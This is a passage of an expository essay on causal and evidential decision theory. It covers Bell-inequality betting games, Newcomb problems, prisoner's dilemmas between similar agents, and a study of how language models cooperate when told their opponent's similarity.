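Identical instructions could explain the first fact alone. Both particles might leave the source with "yes on 1, yes on 2, no on 3", for example, much as the twins start with identical code. But instructions can't explain the second fact. They contain three answers, each "yes" or "no", so at least two must be the same. The particles' answers will therefore match for at least one of the three pairs of different settings (1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3). If experimenters pick one of these pairs at random each time, the answers should match at least a third of the time, but they match only a quarter of the time.

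Limits of this kind are called Bell inequalities, after the physicist John Bell, who derived the first in 1964. His theorem rules out every explanation that combines two assumptions. The first is locality, which means that, given the full earlier state of the particles, what happens at one device does not depend on the setting or result at the other. The second is that this earlier state is independent of the settings the experimenters choose. Allowing the particles some randomness does not avoid the theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* explains, when the results are perfectly correlated, locality implies that the earlier state already determines them.

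Because of the third fact, no one can use the particles to send a message. A person at the second device sees a random sequence, half of it "yes", whatever the person at the first device does. The two can see the pattern only when they compare their records.

### What a causal graph would have to include

The obvious causal graph has arrows from the particles' earlier state to both answers, and from each switch to the answer on its own device. The causal Markov condition then makes each answer independent of everything at the other device, given the earlier state and the local switch. This is Bell's locality assumption, so the graph wrongly predicts that the answers match at least a third of the time.

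One way to explain the correlations between entangled particles is to add causes. *Are Retrocausal Accounts of Entanglement* (2015) lists three options: influences that travel faster than light; retrocausation, in which the measurement settings affect the particles' earlier state; and a causal restriction on the settings. The last option includes superdeterminism, in which something in the past influences both the particles and the experimenters' choices.

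In *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, Wood and Spekkens (2012) identified a problem with all of these. If one switch influenced the distant answer, people should normally be able to signal with it. Since they cannot, the causal influences must balance so exactly that no effect shows in the distant device's statistics. This fine-tuning violates faithfulness, the principle that an observed independence should not result from such a coincidence. According to *A sideways look at faithfulness for quantum correlations* (2020), Wood and Spekkens would keep faithfulness and give up explaining the correlations with ordinary causal graphs.

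Some physicists accept the added causes. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, influences travel faster than light. Myrvold, Genovese and Shimony (2024), in *Notes to Bell's Theorem*, point out that if agents still cannot signal, their knowledge of the underlying state must be limited. Other physicists have developed nonclassical causal models, which are meant to respect both relativity and faithfulness (*Relating Wigner's Friend Scenarios to Nonclassical Causal Compatibility*, 2023).

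### Cavalcanti's game

The physicist Eric Cavalcanti (2010), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, turned these correlations into a decision problem. He first presents it without any physics:

1. Alice, in Amsterdam, has a long row of sealed boxes, each with a red and a green button. When she presses one, a marble of that colour comes out, marked +1 or −1.
2. Charlie, in Brisbane, has a matching row and presses buttons at random at the same moment.
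3. For each pair of boxes, the host multiplies the two numbers. He then averages the products separately for each combination of colours.
4. He calculates F = (red, red) + (red, green) + (green, red) − (green, green), where each bracket is the average for that combination, with Alice's colour first.
5. Alice wins $1,000,000 if F is above 2.8 and nothing otherwise. She can decline to play and take $1,000.

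The host says that each box already contains a numbered red marble and a numbered green one. If a and b are the numbers on Alice's and Charlie's marbles, then F for a single pair of boxes equals a(red) × [b(red) + b(green)] + a(green) × [b(red) − b(green)]. One square bracket is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so F is 2 or −2. If the button presses are independent of the marbles, the average can't exceed 2 except by chance. Yet almost everyone who plays gets about 2.83 and wins. The host attributes this to a mechanism inside the boxes that, when they are created, somehow "knows" which buttons will be pressed and numbers the marbles accordingly.

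Alice should play according to EDT, because she is nearly certain to win $1,000,000 given that she plays. According to CDT as Cavalcanti applies it, she should treat the marbles as fixed and ignore their correlation with her presses. She then expects F to be at most 2, so she values playing at almost nothing and takes the $1,000.

A laboratory can run the same game with entangled particles, using measurement settings for the buttons and results for the numbers. Quantum mechanics allows F to reach 2√2, or about 2.83. The recommendation under CDT now depends on what Alice thinks explains the correlations:

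| Hypothesis | Highest average F she should expect under CDT, according to Cavalcanti |
|---|---|
| The correlations have no causal explanation | 2 |
| Influences travel faster than light | 2.83 |
| Superdeterminism | 2 |
| Retrocausation | 2.83 |

All four hypotheses predict the same observations, so no number of wins would change her credences in them. Cavalcanti argues that she should give at least some credence, ε, to the hypotheses with a limit of 2. Her causal expectation for F is then at most 2ε + 2.83 × (1 − ε), which is below 2.83. The host can set the winning threshold between that maximum and 2.83, and Cavalcanti concludes that she will bet against quantum mechanics whatever the evidence.

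The last step is mistaken, because Alice's payoff depends on whether F passes the threshold, not on its average across hypotheses. If ε is 1%, she should think it 99% likely that F will be about 2.83. Playing is then worth $990,000, far more than $1,000. Changing the offer for declining to $995,000 could repair the argument. Under CDT she should then accept, while under EDT she should play for a nearly certain $1,000,000. So a small credence in superdeterminism can cost her money only when the payment for declining is close to the prize.

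She might dismiss such hypotheses as too improbable to matter, just as people drink tea without worrying that it might destroy the universe. Cavalcanti replies that people can ignore the tea hypothesis because an equally odd one, that *not* drinking tea would destroy the universe, cancels it out. He also thinks there is more reason to take superdeterminism seriously, since he knows of no other hypothesis that fully reconciles relativity with causes that only run forwards.

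The tickle defence, which relies on self-knowledge, also fails in this game. If hidden variables determine the results, Alice cannot learn them even in principle, because knowing them would let her send signals faster than light. She therefore can't screen off the correlation by examining herself.

### Ahmed and Caulton's bets

Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. In a note, they call Cavalcanti's argument invalid because it treats Charlie's choices as if they were Alice's. For Alice, Charlie's choices are part of the state of the world, and CDT lets her believe that the marbles are correlated with them. If she believes this, the limit of 2 no longer follows.

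Their own bets involve only one agent, who controls both three-way switches. Schwarz, in *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*, gives a version with simple payoffs. The agent sets the two switches differently, then bets either that the answers will match or that they will differ. If she is right, the first bet pays $2 and the second pays $1. Given the known frequencies, the first bet has an expected value of 0.25 × $2 = $0.50 and the second 0.75 × $1 = $0.75, so by EDT she should bet that the answers will differ.

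Suppose she thinks the particles carry instructions that are correlated with the settings she will choose, but that her choice does not affect them. If she considers the eight possible sets of instructions equally likely, any two settings give matching answers in four of them. Under CDT, she values the first bet at $1 and the second at $0.50, so she takes the worse one.

Different credences would not help her. Every set of instructions produces at least one match, so the probabilities of a match for the three pairs of settings must add up to at least 1. Twice the largest of these probabilities is therefore at least 1 minus the smallest, so under CDT some bet on a match always looks at least as good as every bet on a difference.

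This covers one of the three hypotheses, out of eight, on which Ahmed and Caulton think CDT fails. The other two treat the link between the devices as a correlation without a cause, either between the two answers or between one device's setting and the other's answer. Ahmed and Caulton argue that the chances used in CDT should measure causal influence. If the answers don't influence each other, the chance of two particular answers is the product of their separate chances. Answers on the same setting are then certain to match only if each separate chance is 0 or 1, which gives the same arithmetic as fixed instructions.

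An agent who is less than certain that the answers will match on the same setting loses out on a different bet. If her causal probability for a match is 0.95, she will refuse to pay $0.97 for a ticket that pays $1 if the answers match, even though they always do.

Ahmed and Caulton extend the argument to anyone who gives any of the three hypotheses some credence. They concede that the argument does not work on the many-worlds interpretation, where every possible result occurs in some branch of reality.

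### Treating the correlation as causal

A causal theorist can avoid these losses by accepting that influences travel faster than light or backwards in time. She then uses the same probabilities as everyone else and plays Cavalcanti's game.

It is unclear whether the results of measuring two entangled particles depend on each other under Lewis's account of counterfactuals. *Relativity, Quantum Entanglement, Counterfactuals, and Causation* (Glynn and Kroedel, 2015) considers his instruction to hold fixed everything before the event one imagines changing. In relativity, observers moving differently can disagree about which of two measurements came first if the measurements are too far apart for light to pass between them, so "before" can be read in more than one way. If we hold fixed only the events from which light could have reached one measurement, the other result would have been different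 had that measurement's result been different. This is true of both measurements, so each result depends on the other. If we instead hold fixed everything that light from the measurement could not reach, neither result depends on the other.

On the first reading, the choice of a twin light-years away still doesn't vary with the agent's choice. The twin's choice is no longer held fixed, but the twins' code is, because it lies in the past of both choices. If the agent had cooperated instead of defecting, a twin running defecting code would still have had only a 0.5% chance of cooperating, because of the stray voltages. A causal theorist can therefore count entanglement as causal and still defect.

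### Treating it as a lawlike link

Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper deny that CDT was ever restricted to causation in a strict sense. They think an agent should set her credence in "if I did A, S would result" equal to the chance of S given A, and that these chances come from quantum theory. She then uses the same chances and makes the same bets under CDT as under EDT. Koberinski and colleagues add that Ahmed and Caulton's argument contradicts the hypotheses it is meant to test. Someone who believes in a brute correlation between the answers denies that their chances are independent, so she has no reason to multiply them.

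Ahmed and Caulton anticipate part of this. They say the chances relevant to CDT can vary between runs and so need not equal the long-run frequencies. Koberinski and colleagues answer that if the chances satisfy a Bell inequality in every run, so does their average, provided the settings are independent of the variation. Schwarz doubts that chances measuring causal influence make sense. Suppose both switches were on setting 3 and the run is over, but the agent hasn't seen the answers. Buying a bet cannot influence the answers. If that made the chance of a match only 1/2, then a match that has already happened would have a chance of 1/2.

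These replies work well against the two hypotheses of brute correlation but are weaker against fixed instructions that are correlated with the settings. Koberinski and colleagues object that a theorem by Bell, Kochen and Specker rules out such instructions for quantum systems in general. But this set-up has only six measurements, three on each side, and instructions that vary with the chosen settings can reproduce all the results.

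According to Gallow, the counterfactuals in CDT by definition hold fixed whatever the choice does not causally influence. On that definition, a theorist who lets a distant answer vary with her choice of setting has accepted a causal influence, even if she does not call it causal.

The laws that govern the twins' machines do not provide a lawlike link between the twins like the one between entangled particles. Once the code is known to be cooperative, the twin cooperates with probability 0.995 whether the agent cooperates or defects. With entangled particles, as Glynn and Kroedel note, the measurement results remain correlated even given the earlier state of the particles and the states of both devices. A rule that admits only correlations that remain given a full description of the past would therefore admit the particles but exclude both the twins and the smoking lesion.

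The agent's role also differs. An experimenter chooses her device's setting but not its result, and the setting gives no evidence about what the distant device will display. A twin's act, however, correlates with the other twin's act. Brute quantum correlations therefore offer little support for cooperation, even if they show that causation is not the only kind of dependence in nature.

### Accepting the losing bet

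A causal theorist can also decline Cavalcanti's game and say, as Lewis said of Newcomb's problem, that the riches were reserved for the irrational. Cavalcanti notes the surprising consequence that the terms on which such agents would play would reveal their credences in hypotheses that no experiment can tell apart. For example, if the prize is $1,000,000 and an agent would accept any payment above $990,000 instead of playing, she gives 1% credence to the hypotheses on which she expects to lose.

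This reply is most natural under superdeterminism, where the past influences both the experimenter's choice and the particles. The twin case has the same structure, with the shared code playing the role of the past, so a causal theorist who accepts the loss in the entanglement game should also defect against her twin. But superdeterminism restores the common cause that entanglement seemed to lack. Someone who already takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem has no new reason to change her mind, except that the entanglement game could be played for money with actual equipment.

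## How much one agent's choice says about another's

An evidential theorist needs to know how often two agents' choices match, but not why. An exact copy's choice almost always matches the original's. Most agents have no exact copies, only people or programs that resemble them to some degree, and whether EDT favours cooperating with these depends on how strong the correlation is.

### How strong the correlation must be

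Let r be the probability that the other player does the same as the agent, whichever act she chooses. With the payoffs used so far, cooperating is worth 3r under EDT and defecting is worth 5 − 4r. She should cooperate when r exceeds 5/7, or about 71%, the same threshold as under FDT. In Newcomb's problem, any probability above 50.05% that the prediction matches her choice is enough to favor one-boxing.

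The gap comes from the payoffs. In any prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs for both players, the threshold is x / (x + y), where x is the difference between the payoffs for exploiting the other player and being exploited, and y is what each player gains if both cooperate instead of both defecting. In the twins' game, the threshold is 5 / (5 + 2). For the two suspects facing prison, it is 8 / (8 + 4), or two thirds, so their 80% confidence was enough. For Newcomb's prizes, it is 1,001,000 / (1,001,000 + 999,000) = 0.5005.

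A single figure for r can mislead, because the other player may be more likely to match cooperation than defection, or the reverse. Let a be the probability that he cooperates if the agent does, and b the probability that he cooperates if she defects. Her expected payoff is 3a if she cooperates and 1 + 4b if she defects. If b is 0.5, cooperating can't have the higher expected payoff, because a would have to be greater than 1. If b is zero, a only has to exceed one third.

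With Newcomb's prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, EDT favours one-boxing if the opaque box is more likely to be full given one-boxing than given two-boxing, by more than 0.001. Neal considers a predictor who predicts correctly for 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. One-boxing then has an expected value of $200,000 and two-boxing $101,000, so EDT favours one-boxing, although a one-boxer has an 80% chance of leaving with nothing. Neal wonders whether supporters of EDT would actually take one box in this case.

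### The other prisoner as a predictor

The low threshold matters to Lewis's argument that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. In his version, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the $1,000 alone. He gets there from Newcomb's problem by removing features he considers inessential:

1. The prediction need not come before the choice, provided the choice has no effect on it.
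2. Nobody has to make a prediction. It is enough that the million depends on some process whose outcome could support one.
3. The best process of this kind is simulation, in which a replica of the player faces a replica of her situation.
4. The replica can be a poor one. Another person in the same predicament will do, if the agent thinks him slightly more reliable than chance.

Each prisoner therefore plays the predictor's role for the other, so both face a Newcomb problem. Lewis calls Prisoners' Dilemmas "the most down-to-earth versions of Newcomb's Problem now available".

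Lewis's prizes make the Prisoner's Dilemma match Newcomb's problem exactly, because defecting, like taking the second box, always adds $1,000. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Causal and evidential decision theory can still conflict, but only if the other prisoner is more than about 71% likely to make the same choice, and an ordinary prisoner might well fall short of that. Lewis allows for this in a note, saying that both theories recommend defecting if the partner is not reliable enough.

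José Luis Bermúdez objects that in a prisoner's dilemma, by definition, neither player knows what the other will choose, while Newcomb's problem requires a probabilistic link between the choice and the prediction. Neal dismisses this as a dispute about words, since two people in Lewis's situation still have to decide, whatever we call it. Neal seems right, because a player can think the other's choice will probably match hers without knowing what it will be. However, Bermúdez's definition fits the usual practice in game theory, which treats the players' choices as independent.

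### Superrationality

Lewis's partners resemble each other only roughly. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) argues that reasoning alone can make agents' choices match much more closely. In 1983 he wrote to twenty friends and asked each for a single letter, C (cooperate) or D (defect), to play against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector facing a cooperator would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would therefore get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. With eleven cooperators and nine defectors, the cooperators would get $30 each and the defectors $63.

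Hofstadter reasons that if logic alone settles the answer, all rational players must reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren on opposite sides of the United States both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. The players therefore either all cooperate or all defect. Since everyone is better off if they all cooperate, a rational player cooperates. Hofstadter calls players who follow this reasoning "superrational".

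A causal theorist can accept that rational players all choose alike and hold that they all defect. The premise that they choose alike doesn't let a player pick which choice is rational, just as schoolchildren who all get 39 on an arithmetic problem don't get it because 39 would be the best number for everyone to get. An evidential theorist can move from that premise to cooperating, because she compares what she should expect given each choice. Superrationality therefore needs EDT, or something like FDT, in addition to shared rationality.

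Hofstadter's friends also gave him little reason to expect agreement, and clever people evidently don't all reason alike about this problem. Of the first seven whose answers he describes, five defected, and one of the two cooperators had tossed a coin. One defector compared the game to choosing between two buttons, one of which always pays more.

Even players who reason alike may have to act differently. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, a trillionaire offers a billion dollars to twenty people, who cannot communicate, on condition that exactly one of them replies, so nobody wins if they all act the same way. The best rule for them all to follow is to reply with a probability of one in twenty, which produces a winner about 38% of the time. Although they would all reason the same way, a person who replied could not infer from her own reply whether the others had replied.

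### Strangers from the same population

Neal accepts that EDT and CDT conflict in the prisoner's dilemma but denies that it is much like the standard Newcomb problem. In his version, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, face the same prizes as Lewis's prisoners. Sue's choice may be a fair guide to Alice's, but it is an equally good guide to the choice of any similar embezzler, such as Mary, and nobody has made a prediction about Alice in particular. Neal therefore compares the dilemma to his "impersonal" Newcomb problem, where the predictor makes one prediction for everybody and two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

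On this account, Alice's choice is evidence about Sue's only because Alice is unsure what fraction of people like them would cooperate, and her own choice is one more observation she can use to estimate it. If she already knew the fraction, and nothing else connected her to Sue, her choice would not be evidence about Sue's.

Suppose Alice's knowledge is equivalent to having seen n other people choose, half of whom cooperated. Her own choice adds one observation, so the probability that Sue cooperates is (n/2 + 1) / (n + 1) if Alice cooperates and (n/2) / (n + 1) if she defects, a difference of 1 / (n + 1). If Alice gains a million dollars when Sue cooperates and a thousand when she herself defects, EDT favours cooperating as long as n is below about 1,000.

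The result is very different with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Setting n at 2, which amounts to treating every possible fraction as equally likely, makes the two probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 2.33, so EDT already recommends defecting. A general resemblance to a stranger gives an evidential theorist reason to cooperate only if the possible gain is very large compared with what she gives up by cooperating, or perhaps if she counts similar agents across a whole universe.

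Neal thinks defecting is right even when EDT favors cooperating. If we paired embezzlers at random, the cooperators would be $1,000 poorer than the defectors on average. Cooperators could do better if people belonged to groups with different rates of cooperation and each person met someone from her own group, but Alice can't control which group she is in. An evidential theorist will answer that Alice doesn't know her group and that her choice is evidence about it, which is the familiar disagreement over common causes. Neal's comparison also fits an exact copy less well, because the copy's choice is much better evidence about the agent's choice than Mary's is about Alice's.

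Arif Ahmed treats voting as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and Neal analyzes it the same way. In a referendum that passes only if more than half of all eligible people vote yes, a selfish supporter knows that her vote will almost certainly change nothing. Under EDT she may still have reason to vote, because her voting is evidence that other supporters will vote too.

Neal then changes the example so that this reasoning looks much less attractive. In an election, tolerant people tend to be liberal and conscientious people conservative. One voter is both tolerant and conscientious, and she supports the liberal candidate. She thinks her decision to vote is evidence only about whether other conscientious people will vote. Voting would therefore be bad news for her side, so by EDT she should stay at home. A causal theorist may also advise her to stay at home, but only because voting takes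 time and is very unlikely to affect the result.

### The tickle defence

Self-knowledge can also weaken a correlation. The tickle defence, which let a smoker under EDT enjoy her cigarettes, applies to the prisoner's dilemma as follows:

1. The two choices are correlated because the players share something, such as their source code, genes or education.
2. What they share affects each player's choice by giving her certain beliefs, desires and inclinations.
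3. The agent can notice her own beliefs, desires and inclinations before she acts.
4. Once she has done so, her act tells her nothing more about what she shares with the other player.
5. The other player is then equally likely to cooperate whatever she does, so by EDT she should defect.

In the example of the two machines that share source code and suffer occasional stray voltages, suppose one agent can read the code and sees that it is cooperative. Her twin will then cooperate with probability 0.995 whatever she does, so her expected payoff is 2.99 if she cooperates and 4.98 if she defects.

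Suppose instead that she feels only an inclination to cooperate, which makes her 90% sure that the code is cooperative. Her twin's probability of cooperating is still 0.994 if she cooperates and 0.048 if she defects, so cooperating is worth 2.98 and defecting 1.19. EDT would favour defecting only if she were at least about 99.5% sure that the code is cooperative.

The defence succeeds when the shared factor affects the agent's behaviour only through motives she can identify, and any remaining variation in her behaviour is independent of the other player's. Two people who both defect out of greed may satisfy this condition. Once one of them recognises her own greed, she already has the evidence that her defection would give her about the other's.

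The tickle defence fails when the agents share the same process of deliberation. In a passage that Neal quotes, Ahmed argues that it is then not enough for an agent to know her desires or which way she is leaning. She would also have to know which decision her deliberation will lead to, and she can find that out only by deciding. If she and her twin are exact copies and she notices that she leans towards cooperating, her twin has noticed the same. If she then thinks of the tickle defence and starts to lean towards defecting, so does her twin. Until she decides, each option remains evidence about her twin's decision.

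This answer creates a difficulty for the smoking lesion, because a lesion could also affect how people deliberate. Neal imagines a world in which everyone enjoys smoking and knows that it does not cause cancer. People with the lesion tend to adopt decision rules, such as CDT, that recommend smoking. No special desire precedes the choice, so a smoker has no tickle to notice, and EDT seems to recommend that she abstain. Neal thinks she should smoke, just as in the ordinary version. He adds that an EDT agent would apparently pay to learn whether she has the lesion and then smoke either way, which he finds clearly irrational.

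Ellery Eells ruled out lesions that change people's decision rule, arguing that rational people all use the same rule, so a lesion could affect only their beliefs and desires. Neal replies that this assumes none of them is mistaken about decision theory, even though philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years. Ahmed also rejects such lesions, arguing that a realistic lesion would make people smoke even if they had never heard of its link with cancer, and so could not work by changing their decision rule. That may be true of lesions, but Neal needs only a world in which everyone has heard of the link.

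### When nobody can check the correlation

A Newcomb player can look up how earlier one-boxers and two-boxers fared, but two complicated programs that meet once have no such record. Suppose Alice and Bob are now programs, each able to read the other's source code but unable to work out in advance what either will do. Alice notices that the same training procedure produced them both and concludes that they will probably choose alike. The correlation is a feature of her beliefs. She assigns high probabilities to mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and low probabilities to the mixed outcomes.

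Alice needs two estimates: how likely Bob is to cooperate if she cooperates, and how likely he is to cooperate if she defects. She can check only the estimate for the option she chooses. Her methods for predicting ordinary mathematical facts improve because she eventually discovers their mistakes, but she has no way to discover a mistake about the option she rejects. Two agents could therefore agree on every mathematical question they can check and still disagree about how strongly their choices are correlated. If one puts r at 65% and the other at 80%, then according to EDT, one should cooperate in the twins' game and the other should defect.

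Such disagreements could prevent cooperation that both sides want. Alice might decide against publicly committing to cooperate with certain kinds of program because she expects Bob to respond badly, when in fact he would have cooperated. Since she never makes the commitment, neither of them sees any evidence that she was wrong. Talking may not help, because a promise is another output of Alice's program, and Bob still has to judge what it indicates about her behaviour.

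Alice and Bob could settle the disagreement by comparing the methods behind their estimates. They could each apply their rules of thumb to other problems whose answers they can check, and give more weight to the rules that do best. More thoroughly, they could combine all their rules and observations in a single learning system, such as a logical inductor, which would weigh the rules against one another. They would still be assuming that a rule that predicts well elsewhere also estimates this correlation well.

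They would also have to stop at the right time, because if the system learns enough to tell what Bob will do, Alice's choice is no longer evidence about his. Occasional random choices would test some of the neglected estimates, but they could also disrupt existing cooperation, and they are useless to an agent who never sees what the other did. These difficulties matter least for near-copies, since any sensible method will predict that they choose alike. FDT doesn't avoid these difficulties, because an agent using it also needs to know what would follow from an output that its function never returns.

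### Telling language models how similar they are

Copies of a language model can play games with each other, and experimenters can tell them how similar they are. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested nine models in five games. Most of the tests used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, and told it that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own. This percentage ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, with ten samples at each level.

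When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Adding the figure had very different effects:

| Model | Cooperation as stated similarity rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always, becoming complete somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity |
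| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% of choices at 80% similarity, then falls to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any level |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, with a slow rise |

The similarity level at which a model should switch to cooperating under EDT depends on what "80% similar" means. If it means an 80% chance that the choices match, the formula given earlier puts the threshold at 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. If it means that the other agent has an 80% chance of copying the model's decision and otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, defecting is worth 1, and the threshold is 50%. The models used both readings. In one response, Claude Haiku used the matching calculation, comparing 1.6 for cooperating with 1.4 for defecting. Qwen used the copying calculation at 40% similarity and defected.

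Kundu and colleagues also raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 and then to 10, which lowered the copying threshold to 20% and then to 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost always once similarity reached 10–30%. This suggests they were weighing the payoffs as well as reacting to a large number.

The researchers had another language model search the models' written reasoning for 17 kinds of consideration. As similarity rose, arguments like Hofstadter's became more common, appearing in up to 96% of responses, and the models moved from treating the other agent's choice as independent of theirs to treating it as correlated. Their own payoffs remained important throughout, but they rarely showed concern for the players' total payoff.

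GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason causally, and defected even at 100% similarity because defecting dominates. Other models were less consistent. At 80% similarity, Claude Haiku gave a causal argument for defecting in one response and an evidential argument for cooperating in another. At 100%, one of its responses started from Hofstadter's premise that both players reason identically, but concluded, as a causal theorist would, that both will defect because defecting dominates.

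The cooperation was often fragile. When the instructions described how different the agents were instead of how similar, Claude Haiku stopped cooperating and Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference. In a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, although the copying threshold there is also 50%. In games where matching the other player was already worthwhile, or where a clash was disastrous, similarity mattered mainly when it was low.

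The models also often failed to distinguish relevant similarity scores from irrelevant ones. Some versions of the experiment based the score on random coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process assigned to each agent. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated at high scores anyway. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated the scores as noise, but at a score of 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. An agent that follows EDT should ignore such a score, because matching coin tosses are no evidence that the other player will make the same choice.

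## Which theory earns more, and by what measure

Agents who treat their choices as evidence about what a predictor has done tend to end up richer than agents who ignore the link. Evidential theorists have built an argument against CDT on this difference, and philosophers know it by the taunt "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out a version that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price published in 2012:

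1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers earn more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see this.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. CDT therefore commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that taking one box is rational.

A causal theorist accepts the first two steps. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replies that two-boxers never had any choice about the million, because their opaque boxes were already empty. The predictor had reserved the money for people he expected to choose irrationally.

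Lewis wanted his opponents to agree that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be, but he found that they can consistently deny it. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave a million for anyone he expects to make the choice that is irrational by EDT. If that choice is one-boxing, the announcement makes one-boxing excellent evidence of a million, so one-boxing is rational by EDT after all. The same is true of two-boxing, so no predictor could carry out the plan. Lewis called the dispute a standoff, and Neal finds no consensus after 57 years.

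Schwarz, in a post also called *Why ain'cha rich?*, traces the disagreement to which agents each side compares. First-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but nobody gets rich by upgrading a ticket. A causal theorist thinks one-boxers resemble the first-class passengers, and so compares only players whose opaque boxes have the same contents. In that comparison, two-boxers always get $1,000 more. An evidential theorist compares all players who had the same information when they chose. Schwarz prefers the causal comparison, but admits that he can't justify it without assuming what is in dispute, and thinks his opponents can't justify theirs either.

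### Two boxes at a dollar each

Causal theorists would have a weaker excuse for losing money in a game they could have declined to play. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes such a game. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer has no coin or other random device that she can't predict.

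A buyer who follows CDT treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his credences that the seller predicted he would take the first box, the second box and neither box, respectively.

- The first box contains $3 unless she predicted he would take it, so its probability of being full is p₀ + p₂.
- The second box's probability of being full is p₀ + p₁.
- The three credences add up to 1, so these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀. At least one of them is therefore 0.5 or more.

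At least one box therefore has an expected value of $1.50 or more, so according to CDT he should pay $1 for it. But whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted the purchase and left that box empty. Its contents are worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so he loses an average of $0.25. According to EDT, he should buy nothing.

The seller could still make money with much less accurate predictions. If she is right 55% of the time, she can use $2.10 instead of $3. At least one box then looks worth $1.05 or more to the buyer, but the one he buys is worth 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.95, on average. Many people are this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that, by October 2020, had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

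Lewis's reply does not fit this case well. A two-boxer makes the best of whatever the boxes hold, but a buyer with an empty box could have had $3 from the other one, or kept his dollar. A causal theorist can point out that someone who declines does badly too, because if the seller foresaw that he would decline, both boxes contain $3 and he has passed up a profit of $2. On this view, the buyer was right to buy and only chose the wrong box, but following CDT usually leads him to that box.

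Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the average loss into a certain one by adding a step. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday, and he knows that he will then follow CDT and buy a box. On Monday he treats that purchase like any other future event and expects to lose $0.25 on it. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

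A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Some influential arguments for maximising expected utility rely on the claim that people who don't are vulnerable to Dutch books, and Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd to accept those arguments and ignore this one. They grant that EDT also leads agents to change their minds. Before a player sees inside two transparent Newcomb boxes, she would pay to commit herself to taking one, but once she has seen inside, she takes both. However, she has learned something in between, whereas nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday.

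### Can a causal theorist avoid the loss?

The calculation for the buyer uses the credences he has before he deliberates. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, prefers a version of CDT on which an act must have the highest expected utility at the moment of choice. As the buyer leans towards the first box, he grows confident that it is empty, so the second looks better. If he leans towards declining, he grows confident that both are full. No choice is stable, and Schwarz thinks the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than an EDT agent, who declines.

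If the seller can foresee it, the buyer has no stable option. Schwarz sees no appeal in the idea that buying is then right, but he can understand the view that no option is permissible and none is forbidden. Oesterheld and Conitzer want a theory that gives good advice even to predictable agents, such as a computer program whose source code the seller has read.

Giving the buyer an unpredictable coin doesn't fully solve the problem either. If he tosses it to pick a box, he gains $0.50 on average, but under orthodox CDT he never strictly prefers tossing it to picking the box that looks better. A seller who can see the toss could also respond by emptying both boxes. Tossing the coin would then cause him to lose money, so he would go back to choosing a box himself.

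*Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon, 2025) defends a cautious version of CDT in a similar problem, where the agent can take a sure $40 or gamble on one of two boxes. This version gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome, for example by squaring its probability. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's game, buying a box with an even chance of holding $3 is then worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so the buyer declines. But as he becomes sure he will decline, he should expect both boxes to be full, and then even a cautious buyer wants one. Solomon accepts a similar limit in his own problem.

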